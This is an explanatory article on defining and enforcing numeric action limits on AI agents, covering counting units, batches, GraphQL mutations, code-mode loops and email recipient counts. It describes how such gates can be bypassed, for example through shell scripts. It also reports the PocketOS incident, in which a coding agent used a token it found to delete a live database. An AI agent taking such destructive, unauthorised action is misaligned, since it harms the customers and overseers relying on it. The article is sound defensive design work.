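# How to count actions in quantity and rate limits on AI agents

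## What a numeric limit on an agent's actions has to specify

A numeric limit on an AI agent caps how much the agent may do, as in "at most 50 emails a day" or "no more than 100 records modified". An agent here is an AI model that acts on other computer systems, usually over many steps and often with nobody approving each one. Operators, the people or firms that put agents to work, set such limits because an agent can repeat a mistake very quickly or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or web page. For example, Nylas, which supplies email connections to software developers, documents a ready-made policy that limits each agent mailbox to 200 emails a day.

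A numeric limit has to define what counts as one action. Suppose an agent limited to "at most 50 emails a day" sends one message to 1,000 people. This is one email if each message counts once, but 1,000 emails, or 20 times the limit, if each recipient's copy counts. Stricter enforcement doesn't resolve this, because the software can't count emails until the term is defined. Google's Gmail limits for organisations avoid the problem by keeping several counts. A user may send 2,000 messages a day and reach a total of 10,000 recipients a day, so a message to 1,000 colleagues counts as one towards the first limit and 1,000 towards the second.

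### Agents, tool calls and gates

A language model by itself only produces text. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. A tool performs a function such as sending an email, looking up an order or issuing a refund. Most tools rely on an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. A mail provider's API, for example, accepts requests to send messages.

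OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how a model uses tools. The developer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model can reply with a *tool call*, which is a request consisting of a tool's name and the values to pass to it, such as `send_email` with an address and some body text. A single reply can contain no calls, one call or several. The application's code, not the model, carries out each call and returns the result. The model then either answers or makes further calls.

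This division of labour allows a limit to be enforced by a *gate*, software outside the model that receives each proposed action before it runs and allows, holds or refuses it. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a method for turning written policies into gates that return either "allow" or "block". These gates may rely only on facts from real tool results and the user's own messages, not on anything the model claims about itself. The permission check in *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running agents inside other software, can also prompt for confirmation.

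A test in *AgentWall* (2026), which presents a gate for agents on a user's own machine, shows the simplest kind of counting. The cap was 30 calls to one tool in 60 seconds. The test issued 35 calls, and the gate allowed the first 30 and denied the last 5, with a matching audit log. The gate enforced the cap exactly, but the cap applied to calls, so each call counted as one regardless of how much it did.

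### Totals and rates

A *quantity limit* caps a total. A *rate limit* caps a total per window, which is the period before the count restarts. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, makes roughly this distinction. Its allocation quotas cap how much of a resource a customer may have (100 virtual machines, for example), and its rate quotas cap use over a stated period. A customer who reaches an allocation quota can delete a machine to make room, while one who reaches a rate quota can wait for the count to restart.

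An agent limited to 50 emails for a whole task cannot regain any of that allowance, since deleting a sent message does not undo the sending. A quantity limit is therefore tighter than a rate limit with the same number. A rate of 50 emails a day still permits 1,500 in a 30-day month, so an operator who considers 1,500 too many needs to set a total as well as a rate.

People also write limits on the size of a single action. In *RATION*, a security framework for agents, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) distinguish these per-action limits, such as "At most $200 per transfer", from total limits, such as "At most 3 emails sent". A per-action limit does not bound the total, because under the $200 limit an agent can still move $20,000 in a hundred transfers. Du and colleagues give an example in which no single action looks large. An attacker plants a log entry that repeatedly induces the agent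 to restart a service it has permission to restart. Each restart complies with the policy, but together they keep the service down.

### The five blanks

Between "at most 50 emails a day" and a rule that a gate can apply there are five blanks to fill.

The *counting unit* is what the limit counts: calls, messages, recipients, rows, attempts or money. Operators can cap more than one unit at a time. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a defence against attacks that make agents use up resources, in which a gateway stops each task at 100 requests to the model and 400 to its tools. The choice of unit can hide a lot of activity. Workspace Studio, Google's builder for automated sequences called flows, caps how many times a user's flows can run each day. A flow can have up to 20 steps, so one user can run twenty times as many steps as another with the same number of runs.

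The second blank is the *triggering event*, which determines when a unit is deducted from the allowance. This can be when the agent requests the action, when the receiving system accepts it, or when the effect occurs. An effect is a change in the world that the action causes. NIST's notice uses the term "external state" for persistent changes outside the agent system. *HarnessPro* (2026), on software that improves an agent's own control program, counts an action when the agent requests it. Its code adds one to the tally before deciding whether to allow the call, so even refused calls count. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) counts an action when its effect occurs. Its agent has an allowance of 60 submissions to a program that predicts protein structures, and only submissions that pass validation and yield a prediction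 count against it.

The difference matters most when actions fail. An agent that fails at every action will soon use up a limit on requests but never reach a limit on effects. As a backstop, the protein system also caps calls to the language model at 600, whatever their purpose. A limit can also count some failures and not others. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), a set of long test tasks for agents, rejected actions generally use up an attempt, but retries of a failed network connection do not.

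The limit must also specify its *scope*, which is whether it adds together the actions of one agent, one task, one user account or a whole organisation. The tool-call limiter from LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, lets a developer set one cap for a single run and another for a thread, whose count persists across runs. A limit set for a whole workspace may still apply to each account separately. An operator attaches the Nylas policy to a workspace, but each account in it gets its own 200 emails a day, so ten accounts can send 2,000. By contrast, Google counts Gmail messages from a user's alternative addresses, from people with delegated access and from the automatic holiday reply towards that one user's limits, though automatically forwarded messages fall under a separate cap. An agent that sends as a delegate therefore shares an allowance with the person whose mailbox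 it uses.

The *window* needs a starting point as well as a length. Google applies the Gmail limits over a rolling 24 hours, whereas Google Cloud's daily quotas reset at midnight Pacific Time, usually 8 a.m. in London. If a limit of 50 emails a day resets at midnight, an agent can send 50 at 11:55 p.m. and another 50 at 12:05 a.m. without breaking it. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. Both kinds of window still let the agent send its whole allowance within a few minutes, so Nylas advises developers to add a tighter hourly cap to the daily one.

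Finally, the rule has to specify *what happens at the limit*. LangChain's limiter can block the excess calls and let the agent continue, raise an error, or end the run immediately. Gmail stops the user from sending new messages for up to 24 hours. The protein system ends experiments when the agent reaches its cap on model calls, but allows up to two more calls so that the agent can submit a final answer. Such an allowance is sensible wherever a sudden stop would leave work unfinished.

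Some responses to reaching a limit make it weaker. In RATION, a call that would break a limit from the user's request never runs. RATION also derives thresholds from past runs of similar tasks, such as a usual number of tool calls. For these, the monitor only holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It raises the threshold by half after each intervention, so five interventions bring it to more than seven times its original value. Du and colleagues intend this to avoid constant interruption, and it may be reasonable for a signal that something is unusual, but it doesn't give an operator a firm ceiling.

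*RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft standard for how web servers announce their limits, is the closest thing to a standard form for such rules. It defines a quota policy by its number, its unit, its "partition" (the scope) and its time window. One of its examples pairs 100 units a minute with 1,000 a day. It also defines an error message that names the policies a client has exceeded. But it leaves out an important part of the rule, the event that uses up a unit. The server decides whether a particular request counts, and the draft doesn't settle whether unsuccessful requests do, so two servers could announce identical limits and count the same client's requests differently.

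### Why the unit is easy to leave out

The draft by Polli and colleagues uses requests as the default unit when a server names none. That default suits the draft's purpose, because rate limits on the web mostly protect a server's capacity, and every request uses some of it. Google Cloud likewise explains its quotas as a way to keep use fair among customers and reduce spikes. Polli and colleagues state that their fields are not meant for access control. An operator who applies the same kind of limit to an agent usually has a different worry, such as how many customers receive a wrong message. A count of requests measures that only if each request reaches about one customer.

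A limit of "fifty emails" is often specific enough for human staff. Someone who answers customers one at a time opens a message, types an address and presses send, so the numbers of actions, messages and recipients stay close together, and the limit means nearly the same thing whichever is counted. The pace at which people work also partly limits how much they do. Du and colleagues point out that designers of access controls have assumed that people act at a limited rate, and could therefore grant them broad privileges without much thought about volume.

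A single tool call can do very different amounts of work. The address field of a `send_email` tool may accept one address, a thousand addresses or the single address of a mailing list. The tool's designer decides how much work fits into a call, and good engineering tends to increase it. OpenAI, for example, advises developers to combine functions that the model always calls one after the other, which turns two calls into one without changing the work done. Similarly, an agent operating a desktop can send a click, some typing and a press of Enter in one request or in three, which is why the speed test *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) counts requests and actions separately. An operator can therefore change what a limit on calls permits by updating a tool, without changing the limit itself.

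### A shop's support agent

Suppose an online shop's customer-support agent may send at most 50 emails and modify at most 100 records a day. This rule is incomplete, though a manager could easily approve it. Its units, "emails" and "records", each have several technical meanings. Its window is a day, but it gives no starting hour. Its scope is clear while the shop runs a single agent but becomes ambiguous once there are two. It also doesn't specify the triggering event or what the gate should do with the fifty-first email.

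The agent's log for one day contains four entries:

- (a) One message to 1,000 addresses.
- (b) One message to a staff mailing list, with three people from outside the shop in copy. The list is a single address with 400 members behind it.
- (c) One database statement that changes 900 rows. The database has a trigger, a small stored program that runs automatically when rows change, and the trigger writes 900 further rows to an audit table, which keeps a history of changes.
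- (d) One message to a single customer. The request timed out, meaning that no answer came back in the time allowed, and the software retried it twice. Two copies reached the customer.

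## Tool calls, turns and batches: how much one call can contain

A gate that counts tool calls would record the first three entries in the shop's log as one call each: the message to 1,000 addresses, the message to the mailing list and the statement that changed 900 rows. It would probably record the fourth entry as one call too, since the software, not the model, repeated the request. The day's total would then be four calls, well within any limit the shop is likely to set. The more one call can contain, the further the count can fall below the amount of work done.

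### Responses, calls, batches and operations

An agent's run divides into nested units. The largest is the *model response*, often called a *turn*, which is everything the model produces each time the application calls it. A response can contain several tool calls, and a tool call can contain a batch of operations. An *operation* is the smallest piece of work that the receiving system treats separately, such as one click, one deletion or one edit to a spreadsheet.

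In the desktop speed test by Aggarwal and colleagues, a click, some typing and a press of Enter count as three actions. They make one batch if the agent sends them together and three if it sends them separately. The test also counts model responses, because a single response can lead to several batches or none.

The three counts can differ widely. On a set of long desktop tasks, one configuration of Meta's model Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 94 responses, 147 batches and 833 actions per task. Under a limit of 100, the average task would finish if the limit counted responses, but it would stop about two-thirds of the way through if the limit counted batches and about an eighth of the way through if it counted actions.

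An operator can't fix this with a conversion factor, because the number of actions per batch depends on the model. On the same tasks, Muse Spark averaged 5.7 actions per batch, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its low reasoning setting, averaged 1.6. If an operator switched from Gemini to Muse Spark and kept the same limit on batches, the limit would allow more than three times as many actions.

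Even an action has no fixed size. Aggarwal and colleagues count actions as the agent submits them, so typing text is one action however long the text is. An agent using an ordinary mail program could type 1,000 addresses in one action and click "Send" in the next.

### What existing caps leave uncounted

Most agent software comes with a cap, usually on responses or tool calls. LangChain's limiter doesn't check what each tool call contains. The gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* caps requests to the model and to tools, and also limits the time for each call, the size of each tool's result, the time for the whole task and the number of tokens, the fragments of words in which providers measure and price text. These constraints limit waste, but they would be unlikely to catch a call that changes a thousand records and returns the word "done", since such a call is quick, returns little and uses few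 tokens.

Caps on responses have a similar gap. They are useful against an agent stuck in a loop, because each pass uses up a response, but they don't prevent an agent from doing a great deal of harm in one response, which adds only one to the count.

Aggarwal and colleagues allowed 500 batches per task in several of their experiments and did not count the actions inside each batch. To limit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to one action at a time, they needed a separate rule. Their software rejected any request with more than one action and refused further actions until the agent had fetched a new screenshot. Without the second condition, the agent could have sent a string of one-action requests without looking at the screen in between, which would have been effectively the same as sending a batch.

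Limiting the number of tool calls per response can also lead an agent to put more actions in each call. Aggarwal and colleagues ran the open model Kimi K3 with and without a limit of one tool call per response. Under the limit, the model could still put several desktop actions into a block of code. At the high reasoning setting, the number of batches per task was nearly the same (8.9 with the limit and 8.8 without), but the number of actions rose from 60 to 114. The effect was much smaller at the other two settings tested, so its size is uncertain, but the average batch contained more actions under the limit at all three settings.

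### How services count a batch

Many web services accept batches, mainly because each separate request over a network takes time. They differ in how much of the sender's allowance a batch uses.

Gmail's API accepts up to 100 calls in one batch. Google counts a batch of *n* requests as *n* requests, explaining that its servers split the batch into separate requests before processing it. Google's *Send batch requests* gives the same rule for the Admin SDK, a set of tools for administrators, which allows up to 1,000 calls per batch.

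Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's email, calendars and files, accepts up to 20 requests in a batch, according to Microsoft's *Combine multiple HTTP requests using JSON batching*. Microsoft checks each request against its limits separately, and those over the limit fail with error 429 (too many requests), so a batch can partly succeed. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Primer* (2026), a guide for administrators, warns that batching does not avoid the limits. Its sample script, which updates user accounts in batches, checks the result for each user and pauses for a fifth of a second between batches.

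Google Sheets, by contrast, counts a batch and all its subrequests as one request, according to Google's *Usage limits*. A user can make 60 write requests a minute, with no daily maximum, so 60 batches of 1,000 small edits would make 60,000 edits in a minute without exceeding the quota. Requests have no hard size limit, although Google recommends staying under 2 MB. If one subrequest in a Sheets batch is invalid, the whole batch fails and none of its edits are applied. Google's *Batch requests* says that a batch also counts as one request in Google Docs, and Google encourages developers to batch whenever they can.

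Google applies the Sheets convention directly to agents. It runs a server that offers Sheets functions to AI models through MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The server counts each call to a tool such as `update_values` as one write request.

The table shows how each service would count 100 small operations that a program sends in the fewest possible batches.

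| Service | Batches sent | Requests counted |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail API | 1 | 100 |
| Google Admin SDK | 1 | 100 |
| Microsoft Graph | 5 | 100 |
| Google Sheets | 1 | 1 |
| Google Docs | 1 | 1 |

Both conventions, like most rate limits on the web, protect the service's capacity. A Gmail batch needs fewer connections than separate calls, but the servers still process every call in it, so counting the calls tracks the load. A Sheets batch arrives as one combined update, which presumably takes less work to process than a hundred separate ones, and counting it as one request encourages developers to combine their edits. Neither convention measures how much damage an agent's mistake would do. In Sheets, for example, deleting a full worksheet and changing the colour of a cell are one subrequest each.

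Gmail also has methods that act on many messages in one call, and the rule about *n* requests doesn't apply to them. One, `batchDelete`, permanently deletes up to 1,000 messages, according to Nylas. It uses 50 quota units, a weighted measure of use, while deleting a single message uses 10. A user's limit of 6,000 units a minute therefore allows 600 single deletions or up to 120,000 batched ones. Nylas advises developers to move messages to the trash in bulk instead, which uses the same 50 units and leaves 30 days to recover them.

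Developers can easily get these conventions wrong. A different guide from Nylas states that a Graph batch counts as one request, which contradicts Microsoft's own documentation. The guide gives a limit of 10,000 requests in ten minutes for one application on one mailbox. A developer who trusted it would expect to fit 200,000 batched operations into that limit, but Microsoft would start rejecting them after 10,000. That mistake causes errors but no harm, whereas the opposite mistake is more dangerous. An operator who wrongly assumes that Sheets counts every edit would believe that a quota of 60 writes a minute limits an agent to 60 changes, when it could make many more.

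An operator's own gate doesn't have to follow the service's convention. A batch request lists its operations, so the gate can count them before letting the request through. If the limit is 50 emails, the gate can refuse a batch of 51 or pass it to a person.

### Many operations in one GraphQL request

Counting the items is harder when they don't come as a plain list. A conventional web API tends to give each kind of operation its own address, and one request usually performs one operation. An API that uses GraphQL, a language for making requests, usually has a single address, to which the client sends a text describing what it wants. A text that changes data begins with the word `mutation` and can contain several changes. For example, `mutation { a: deleteFile(id: 1) b: deleteFile(id: 2) }` deletes two files, and the labels `a` and `b` distinguish the results. Some servers also accept a list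 of such texts in one request.

Software that limits web requests counts each of these cases as one request, so attackers can get round limits on guessing. If a site allows five login requests a minute, an attacker who puts 200 password guesses into each request gets 1,000 guesses a minute. The usual security advice is therefore to parse the text of each request and count the operations in it, as well as counting requests. The same reasoning applies to an agent's gate, though the agent may put many operations into one request simply because this is efficient.

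### Code that calls tools

A batch or a GraphQL text shows how many operations it contains, but a program often doesn't. Some agents act by writing code that calls the tools. Researchers call one version of this CodeAct, and developers use names such as "programmatic tool calling" and "code mode" for closely related features. The model replies with a block of code, and an interpreter runs it, including any tool calls inside. The shop's agent could write a two-line loop that emails every customer on a list. If the list has 4,000 names, one response from the model produces 4,000 emails, and a gate that treats the whole block as one tool call counts them as a single action.

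The gate has to sit between the code and the tools and count each call as the code makes it. It can't count the calls from the code beforehand, because how many times the loop runs depends on data that the program fetches while it runs.

In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a test system with a counter in that position. A turn is one attempted call to the model, and each turn runs at most one block of Python code. They capped an episode at 40 turns, and a failed or rejected reply from the model used up a turn even though no code ran. A separate cap limited the tool calls in each block, and the system stopped code that reached this cap just before its next tool call. With a cap of 25 calls per block, an agent could make up to 1,000 tool calls in 40 turns, and with a cap of 80 it could make up to 3,200 in the same number of turns.

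Their results also show a drawback of stopping code partway. In the main task, the agent had to inspect items with hidden properties and then choose the most valuable set within a weight limit. This took roughly 50 tool calls, which fit into one block under the cap of 80 but not under the cap of 25. May and colleagues ran the agents on two kinds of interpreter, one that kept the program's variables from turn to turn and one that erased them after each turn. They had trained each agent for one kind or the other.

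An agent that had learned to rely on lasting variables, and still had them, reached 77% of the best possible value under the loose cap and 66% under the tight one. When the interpreter erased variables, the same agent reached 61% under the loose cap and 7% under the tight one. The tight cap cut off its inspection loop, the interpreter erased the partial results, and the agent started again from the beginning. It averaged 681 inspections per task but covered only about 26 different items. An agent trained for the interpreter that erased variables also dropped under the tight cap, from 51% to 26%.

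May and colleagues trained these small models specially for the experiment, so larger commercial agents may recover better from an interruption. Still, any agent that loses its record of what it has done may repeat an action. Inspecting an item twice only wastes time, but if the gate stops a mailing loop after 25 messages and the agent has lost its record of who received one, it may write to the same 25 people again. A cap inside code therefore needs a lasting record, readable by the agent, of what the code has already done.

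The counter also works only for tools that pass through it. Many agents have a *shell* tool, which runs any command the model types, including scripts the model has written. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, tested an agent whose only tools were a shell and a tool for submitting its answer. On 100 programming tasks, it did about as well as Claude Code and Codex, commercial coding agents with around 20 tools each. Park and colleagues found that current models could chain shell commands or write scripts in place of the missing tools.

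For an agent like this, the number of tool calls is a very poor measure of the number of operations. A script can also contact an outside service directly, if it has network access and the right credentials. Only the one shell command then passes through the gate, and the requests that follow bypass it. To count such an agent's emails reliably, an operator has to place the counter where the mail leaves, for instance in a relay that holds the only password to the mail account.

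### Why calls tend to grow

Larger calls can save an agent's operator money, which gives developers a reason to encourage them. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the application sends it the whole history of the task, called the *context*, each time. Providers store the part they have already processed and charge a reduced rate for reading it again, but they charge it on every call, so doing the same work in fewer, larger calls can reduce the bill.

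At the prices that Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, reading back 100,000 tokens of context costs 2.2 cents. If an agent with that much context sends 50 emails, reading the context costs at least $1.10 when each email is sent in a separate turn, but 2.2 cents when all 50 are sent in one turn. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in records of real sessions, where runs with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much as runs with similar amounts of context and fewer calls.

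They then tried to encourage batching. Forcing it through the software was unreliable, especially with smaller models. A simple instruction in the prompt worked best, cutting the number of turns by up to 30%, with an average of 1.8 tool calls per turn.

But batching doesn't always save money. When Park and colleagues tested the instruction by itself on programming tasks with GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, the number of turns fell by 19% but the total cost rose by 2%. The model made 11% more tool calls, some of them unnecessary and apparently added just to have something to batch. Batching saves money when the agent does the same work in fewer turns, which a less capable model may not do. The result is also a problem for anyone who limits turns, because the agent made more tool calls in fewer turns.

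Batching actions into one call also saves time. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted GPT-6 Astra to one action at a time, its score stayed the same but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127. They advise developers to batch actions whenever the agent doesn't need to see the screen between them. Better tools can also fit more work into one call. Park and colleagues gave agents a searchable index of a large document collection, which let one database query replace a chain of separate searches, and the number of search calls fell by up to 80%.

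A limit on calls or turns can therefore weaken over time without anyone trying to get around it. Batching also removes chances to notice a mistake. If an agent sends 50 emails in one turn, it sees the results only after all 50 have gone. Sending one per turn would let it see the first result before writing the second email, and it might stop if the first one bounced or had the wrong name in it.

### The PocketOS deletion

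A count of calls can greatly understate the damage an agent does. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that it deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, with one API call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Crane said that customers lost reservations and new signups, and that some could not find the records of people who had come to collect their cars.

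Tom's Hardware reported that the agent had been working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gave Railway's account of what happened next. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file on the user's machine. It used the token to send Railway's GraphQL API a mutation called `volumeDelete` with the identifier of one storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, so the API accepted the request as it would have accepted one from a person's script.

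Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a user deleted on its website. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, an employee explained that this delay covered only deletions through the website and that the API call `volumeDelete` took effect immediately and permanently.

Railway did recover PocketOS's database, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. His account of the backups was milder than Crane's. He wrote that the deletion had cascaded to them, which made them look "unavailable" on the website, and that Railway keeps separate copies off site in case of disasters. Railway has since changed the API so that every deletion, including the deletion of backups, waits 48 hours. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery and the delay.

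A limit of one would have allowed this deletion whether it counted calls, batches, GraphQL operations or volumes, because the agent deleted one volume with one operation in one request. Parsing the GraphQL text works against packed requests, but here it would have found a single item. The amount of data on the volume mattered, and the request contained only an identifier. To get that amount, a gate would have had to query Railway before letting the request through. Database statements present the same difficulty, since a short statement can change any number of rows.

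The only numeric limit that could have prevented the deletion is zero, which amounts to a ban or a rule that a person must approve every deletion. Railway also offers tokens that cover a single project or one environment within it, and a token confined to the staging environment couldn't have deleted the live volume. Railway's own remedy makes each deletion reversible for two days, without limiting the number of deletions. This protects a customer who notices the loss within that time.

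## Emails: messages, recipients, copies and mailing lists

The shop's limit of 50 emails a day has a similar problem to a limit on deletions, because one email can reach any number of people. Email is easier to count than the PocketOS volume was in one respect, since the request usually contains the addresses. But an address isn't always one person, and the large mail providers count addresses differently.

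### How one message becomes many copies

Mail servers pass messages to each other through the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The protocol's standard, *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), divides each item of mail into an envelope and its content. The content is the body text and a header, which includes the To and Cc lines that readers see. The envelope holds the sender's address and a separate list of delivery addresses. The sending program issues one `RCPT` command for each delivery address and then transmits the content.

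Mail servers deliver to the addresses in the envelope, whatever the header contains. A mail program normally builds the envelope from the To, Cc and Bcc fields, then leaves the Bcc addresses out of the header so that other recipients can't see them. A gate that counted only the addresses in the header would therefore miss every blind copy. If an agent put one customer in the To field and 999 in Bcc, the gate would count one recipient instead of 1,000.

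An address on the envelope can also belong to a mailing list. The server hosting the list replaces the list's address with the members' addresses and sends a copy to each. Under the standard, servers should use the addresses on the list unchanged, so a person on two lists may receive two copies, although some mail systems remove duplicates.

"One email" can therefore mean any of four things:

- A *message*, which is one text that the agent sends once.
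- An *address* that the agent or its mail program puts on the envelope.
- A *delivery*, which is one copy reaching one mailbox.
- A *distinct person* reached, however many copies that person gets.

The shop's entry (b) was one message to four addresses: a staff list of 400 and three outsiders in copy. It led to 403 deliveries and reached up to 403 people. If the agent sent five such messages to the same addresses in a day, the totals would be 5 messages, 20 addresses and 2,015 deliveries, but still at most 403 people.

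Messages and addresses are the easiest to count, because a gate can check both before anything is sent. Deliveries are harder, because a server may accept a message and later fail to deliver it, reporting the failure in a separate email. A retry after a timeout can also deliver extra copies. People are harder still, since one person may have two addresses and several may read the same `orders@` mailbox. In practice, systems that try to count people count distinct addresses.

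### Google's parallel limits

Besides the daily limits on messages and total recipients described earlier, Google has three others. The table gives all five for a paid Google Workspace account and shows how five messages to the same ten colleagues would count towards each.

| Limit | Maximum | Five messages to the same ten colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 2,000 | 5 |
| Recipients per message | 2,000, of whom 500 external | 10 in each |
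| Total recipients per day | 10,000 | 50 |
| External recipients per day | 3,000 | 0 |
| Unique recipients per day | 3,000, of whom 2,000 external | 10 |

The example is Google's, except for the assumption that the ten people are colleagues. The total recipient count is 50 because each address counts every time a message goes to it, and the unique recipient count is 10 because each address counts only once a day.

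The limit an agent reaches first depends on how it sends email. An agent that sends each message to a different external recipient reaches the message limit and the limit on unique external recipients together, at 2,000. An agent that sends a newsletter to a different group of 500 customers each time reaches the recipient limit after four messages. An agent that keeps writing to the same person can send 2,000 messages in a day before it reaches the message limit, because that person counts as only one unique recipient.

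The maximum number of recipients per message also depends on the route. A message sent through the Gmail API can have 500 recipients in total, and one sent from an ordinary mail program over SMTP can have 100. If the 1,000 addresses in the shop's entry (a) belonged to customers, Gmail wouldn't accept the message by any of these routes. The agent could still reach all 1,000 customers by sending two messages with 500 recipients each, and it would stay well within Google's daily limits. A cap on recipients per message can therefore help catch a single large mistake, but it does little to limit how many people the agent reaches in a day.

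### Microsoft's two ways of counting a list

Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, has one limit for each mailbox and another for the whole organisation, and the two limits treat mailing lists in opposite ways.

Microsoft lets each mailbox send to up to 10,000 recipients in any 24 hours, and to up to 1,000 per message. For both limits, a list in the organisation's shared address book counts as one recipient, even if it has 100,000 members, the maximum. A list in a user's own contacts counts member by member, so a list of 400 people counts as 400 recipients. The difference is probably because a mail program expands a personal list before sending the message, whereas Microsoft's servers expand a shared list afterwards.

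Providers have openly recommended lists as a way to stay under a limit. Microsoft's *Bulk E-Mail and Daily Recipient Rate Limits*, written when the limit was 1,500 recipients a day, calls groups the best way to avoid exceeding it. It explains that a group of 100 people counts as one recipient, while typing their addresses individually counts as 100. An old edition of Google's *Sending limits* also suggested groups to customers who needed to send a lot of mail. In the comments on Microsoft's *Customizable Tenant-level Recipient Limits* (2020), a customer asked whether a list of more than 1,000 people could bypass the limit on recipients per message, and a Microsoft employee confirmed that a shared list counts as one.

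The advice is reasonable for a university that wants to email all its students. As a separate safeguard, Microsoft requires any list with 5,000 or more members to either restrict who can send to it or have a moderator approve each message.

The limit for the whole organisation counts differently. Microsoft calls a customer organisation's account a *tenant*, and caps the number of external recipients that each tenant can send to in any 24 hours. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025), the cap for a paying tenant is

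500 × (number of email licences)^0.7 + 9,500.

For 1,000 licences this gives 72,446 external recipients a day, or about 72 per licence. The exponent makes the allowance grow more slowly than the number of licences, so a tenant with 100,000 licences gets about 16 per licence. Microsoft began enforcing the cap on small tenants in April 2025 and scheduled enforcement on the largest for April 2026.

For this cap, Microsoft expands a list, and any lists inside it, into individual members before counting recipients. A message to a list with 1,000 external members counts as 1,000. In an example from Practical 365's *After March 31, 2025, Exchange Online Meters Outbound Email to External Recipients*, a message to a list with 65 internal and 12 external members adds 12 to the tenant's count, adds one to the sender's mailbox count and produces 77 deliveries.

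If the shop used Exchange, and everyone on its staff list had a company address, entry (b) would count as follows.

| What the limit counts | Entry (b) |
|---|---|
| Messages | 1 |
| Recipients, under the mailbox limit | 4 |
| External recipients, under the tenant limit | 3 |
| Deliveries | 403 |

A single message can also use little of the mailbox limit but exceed the tenant limit. Suppose a company with 1,000 licences has fifteen lists of 4,999 customers each. One message addressed to all fifteen adds 15 to the agent's mailbox count, out of 10,000, but 74,985 to the tenant's count, which is more than the company's daily limit. Microsoft blocks further mail to external recipients once a tenant is over its limit, so one message from an agent could stop every employee from emailing customers for up to 24 hours.

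Microsoft planned, but never introduced, a limit that would have reduced this kind of risk. Microsoft's *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024) announced that each mailbox could send to at most 2,000 external recipients a day within its total of 10,000. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) reports that Microsoft first intended to introduce the limit in January 2025 and postponed it after customers objected. In January 2026, Microsoft's *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) canceled it "indefinitely" because customers had said that it would disrupt their work and that the available bulk mail services were too limited. An operator who wants to cap how many external recipients an agent's mailbox can write to therefore has to build that cap into a gate.

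Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026) cuts the allowance of trial tenants from 5,000 external recipients a day to 500. It also limits new tenants to 10% of the standard allowance in their first month and 25% in their second. The standard formula stays the same. Microsoft expects to finish introducing these changes by the end of November 2026.

### What each unit protects

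Limiting the number of messages mainly protects the mail system. Microsoft describes its limit of 30 messages a minute as a way to stop one sender from using too much of the system's resources. When a user exceeds it, Exchange generally holds the extra messages until the following minutes. An agent emailing one person at a time at this rate would take about five and a half hours to reach the mailbox limit of 10,000 recipients. The message limit slows the agent down, which gives someone time to notice, but it does not keep the day's total low.

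External deliveries matter more for the sender's reputation. Mail providers filter or block senders whose mail draws many complaints, and a block can also affect a company's ordinary invoices. A count of external deliveries should include repeated copies, because each can lead to another complaint. Microsoft's tenant limit counts 1,000 messages to the same outside recipient as 1,000.

Counting distinct external recipients comes closer to the number of strangers an agent disturbs, but not every external recipient is a stranger. Microsoft classes a recipient as external if their address uses a domain that the tenant hasn't registered as its own, so the count includes long-standing customers and colleagues in a sister company that has its own tenant. To count strangers, a gate needs a record of who has written to the organisation before.

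Protecting one person's inbox requires a limit per recipient, which none of these counts provides. Exchange limits each mailbox to receiving 3,600 messages an hour, of which a single sender may account for a third. Microsoft intends this to protect against "mail storms", and 1,200 messages an hour from one sender is far more than a person could put up with. An operator worried about pestering would choose a much lower limit, such as two messages per customer per day.

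How all of these limits apply depends on whose allowance the mail provider counts a message against. Gmail counts a delegate's messages against the mailbox owner's allowance, while Exchange counts them against the delegate's. An agent with delegated access to ten people's mailboxes could therefore use ten allowances in Gmail but only its own in Exchange.

### Recipients that the agent doesn't enter itself

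Counting the addresses that an agent supplies isn't always enough, because other software, or the agent's own earlier actions, can add recipients.

A mailing list can contain other lists. An `all-staff` list, for example, might contain four departmental lists and no individual addresses. A gate that looks up only its direct members would count four recipients for a message that reaches 400 people. The gate has to keep expanding lists until only individual addresses remain, then remove duplicates if the limit is on distinct people. It can't do this for a list at another organisation, because that organisation's server expands the list. A post to a public mailing list with 10,000 subscribers looks like a message to one external address, so an operator may want a separate rule for known lists.

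If an agent can edit a mailing list, it can change how many people a message reaches without changing the message. It could add 1,000 customers to a list of ten and then send one email to the list. The gate would catch this if it counted the list's current members when the email is sent, rather than those in a saved copy. The operator can also bar the agent from editing any list it can email, which is simpler and doesn't depend on a correct count.

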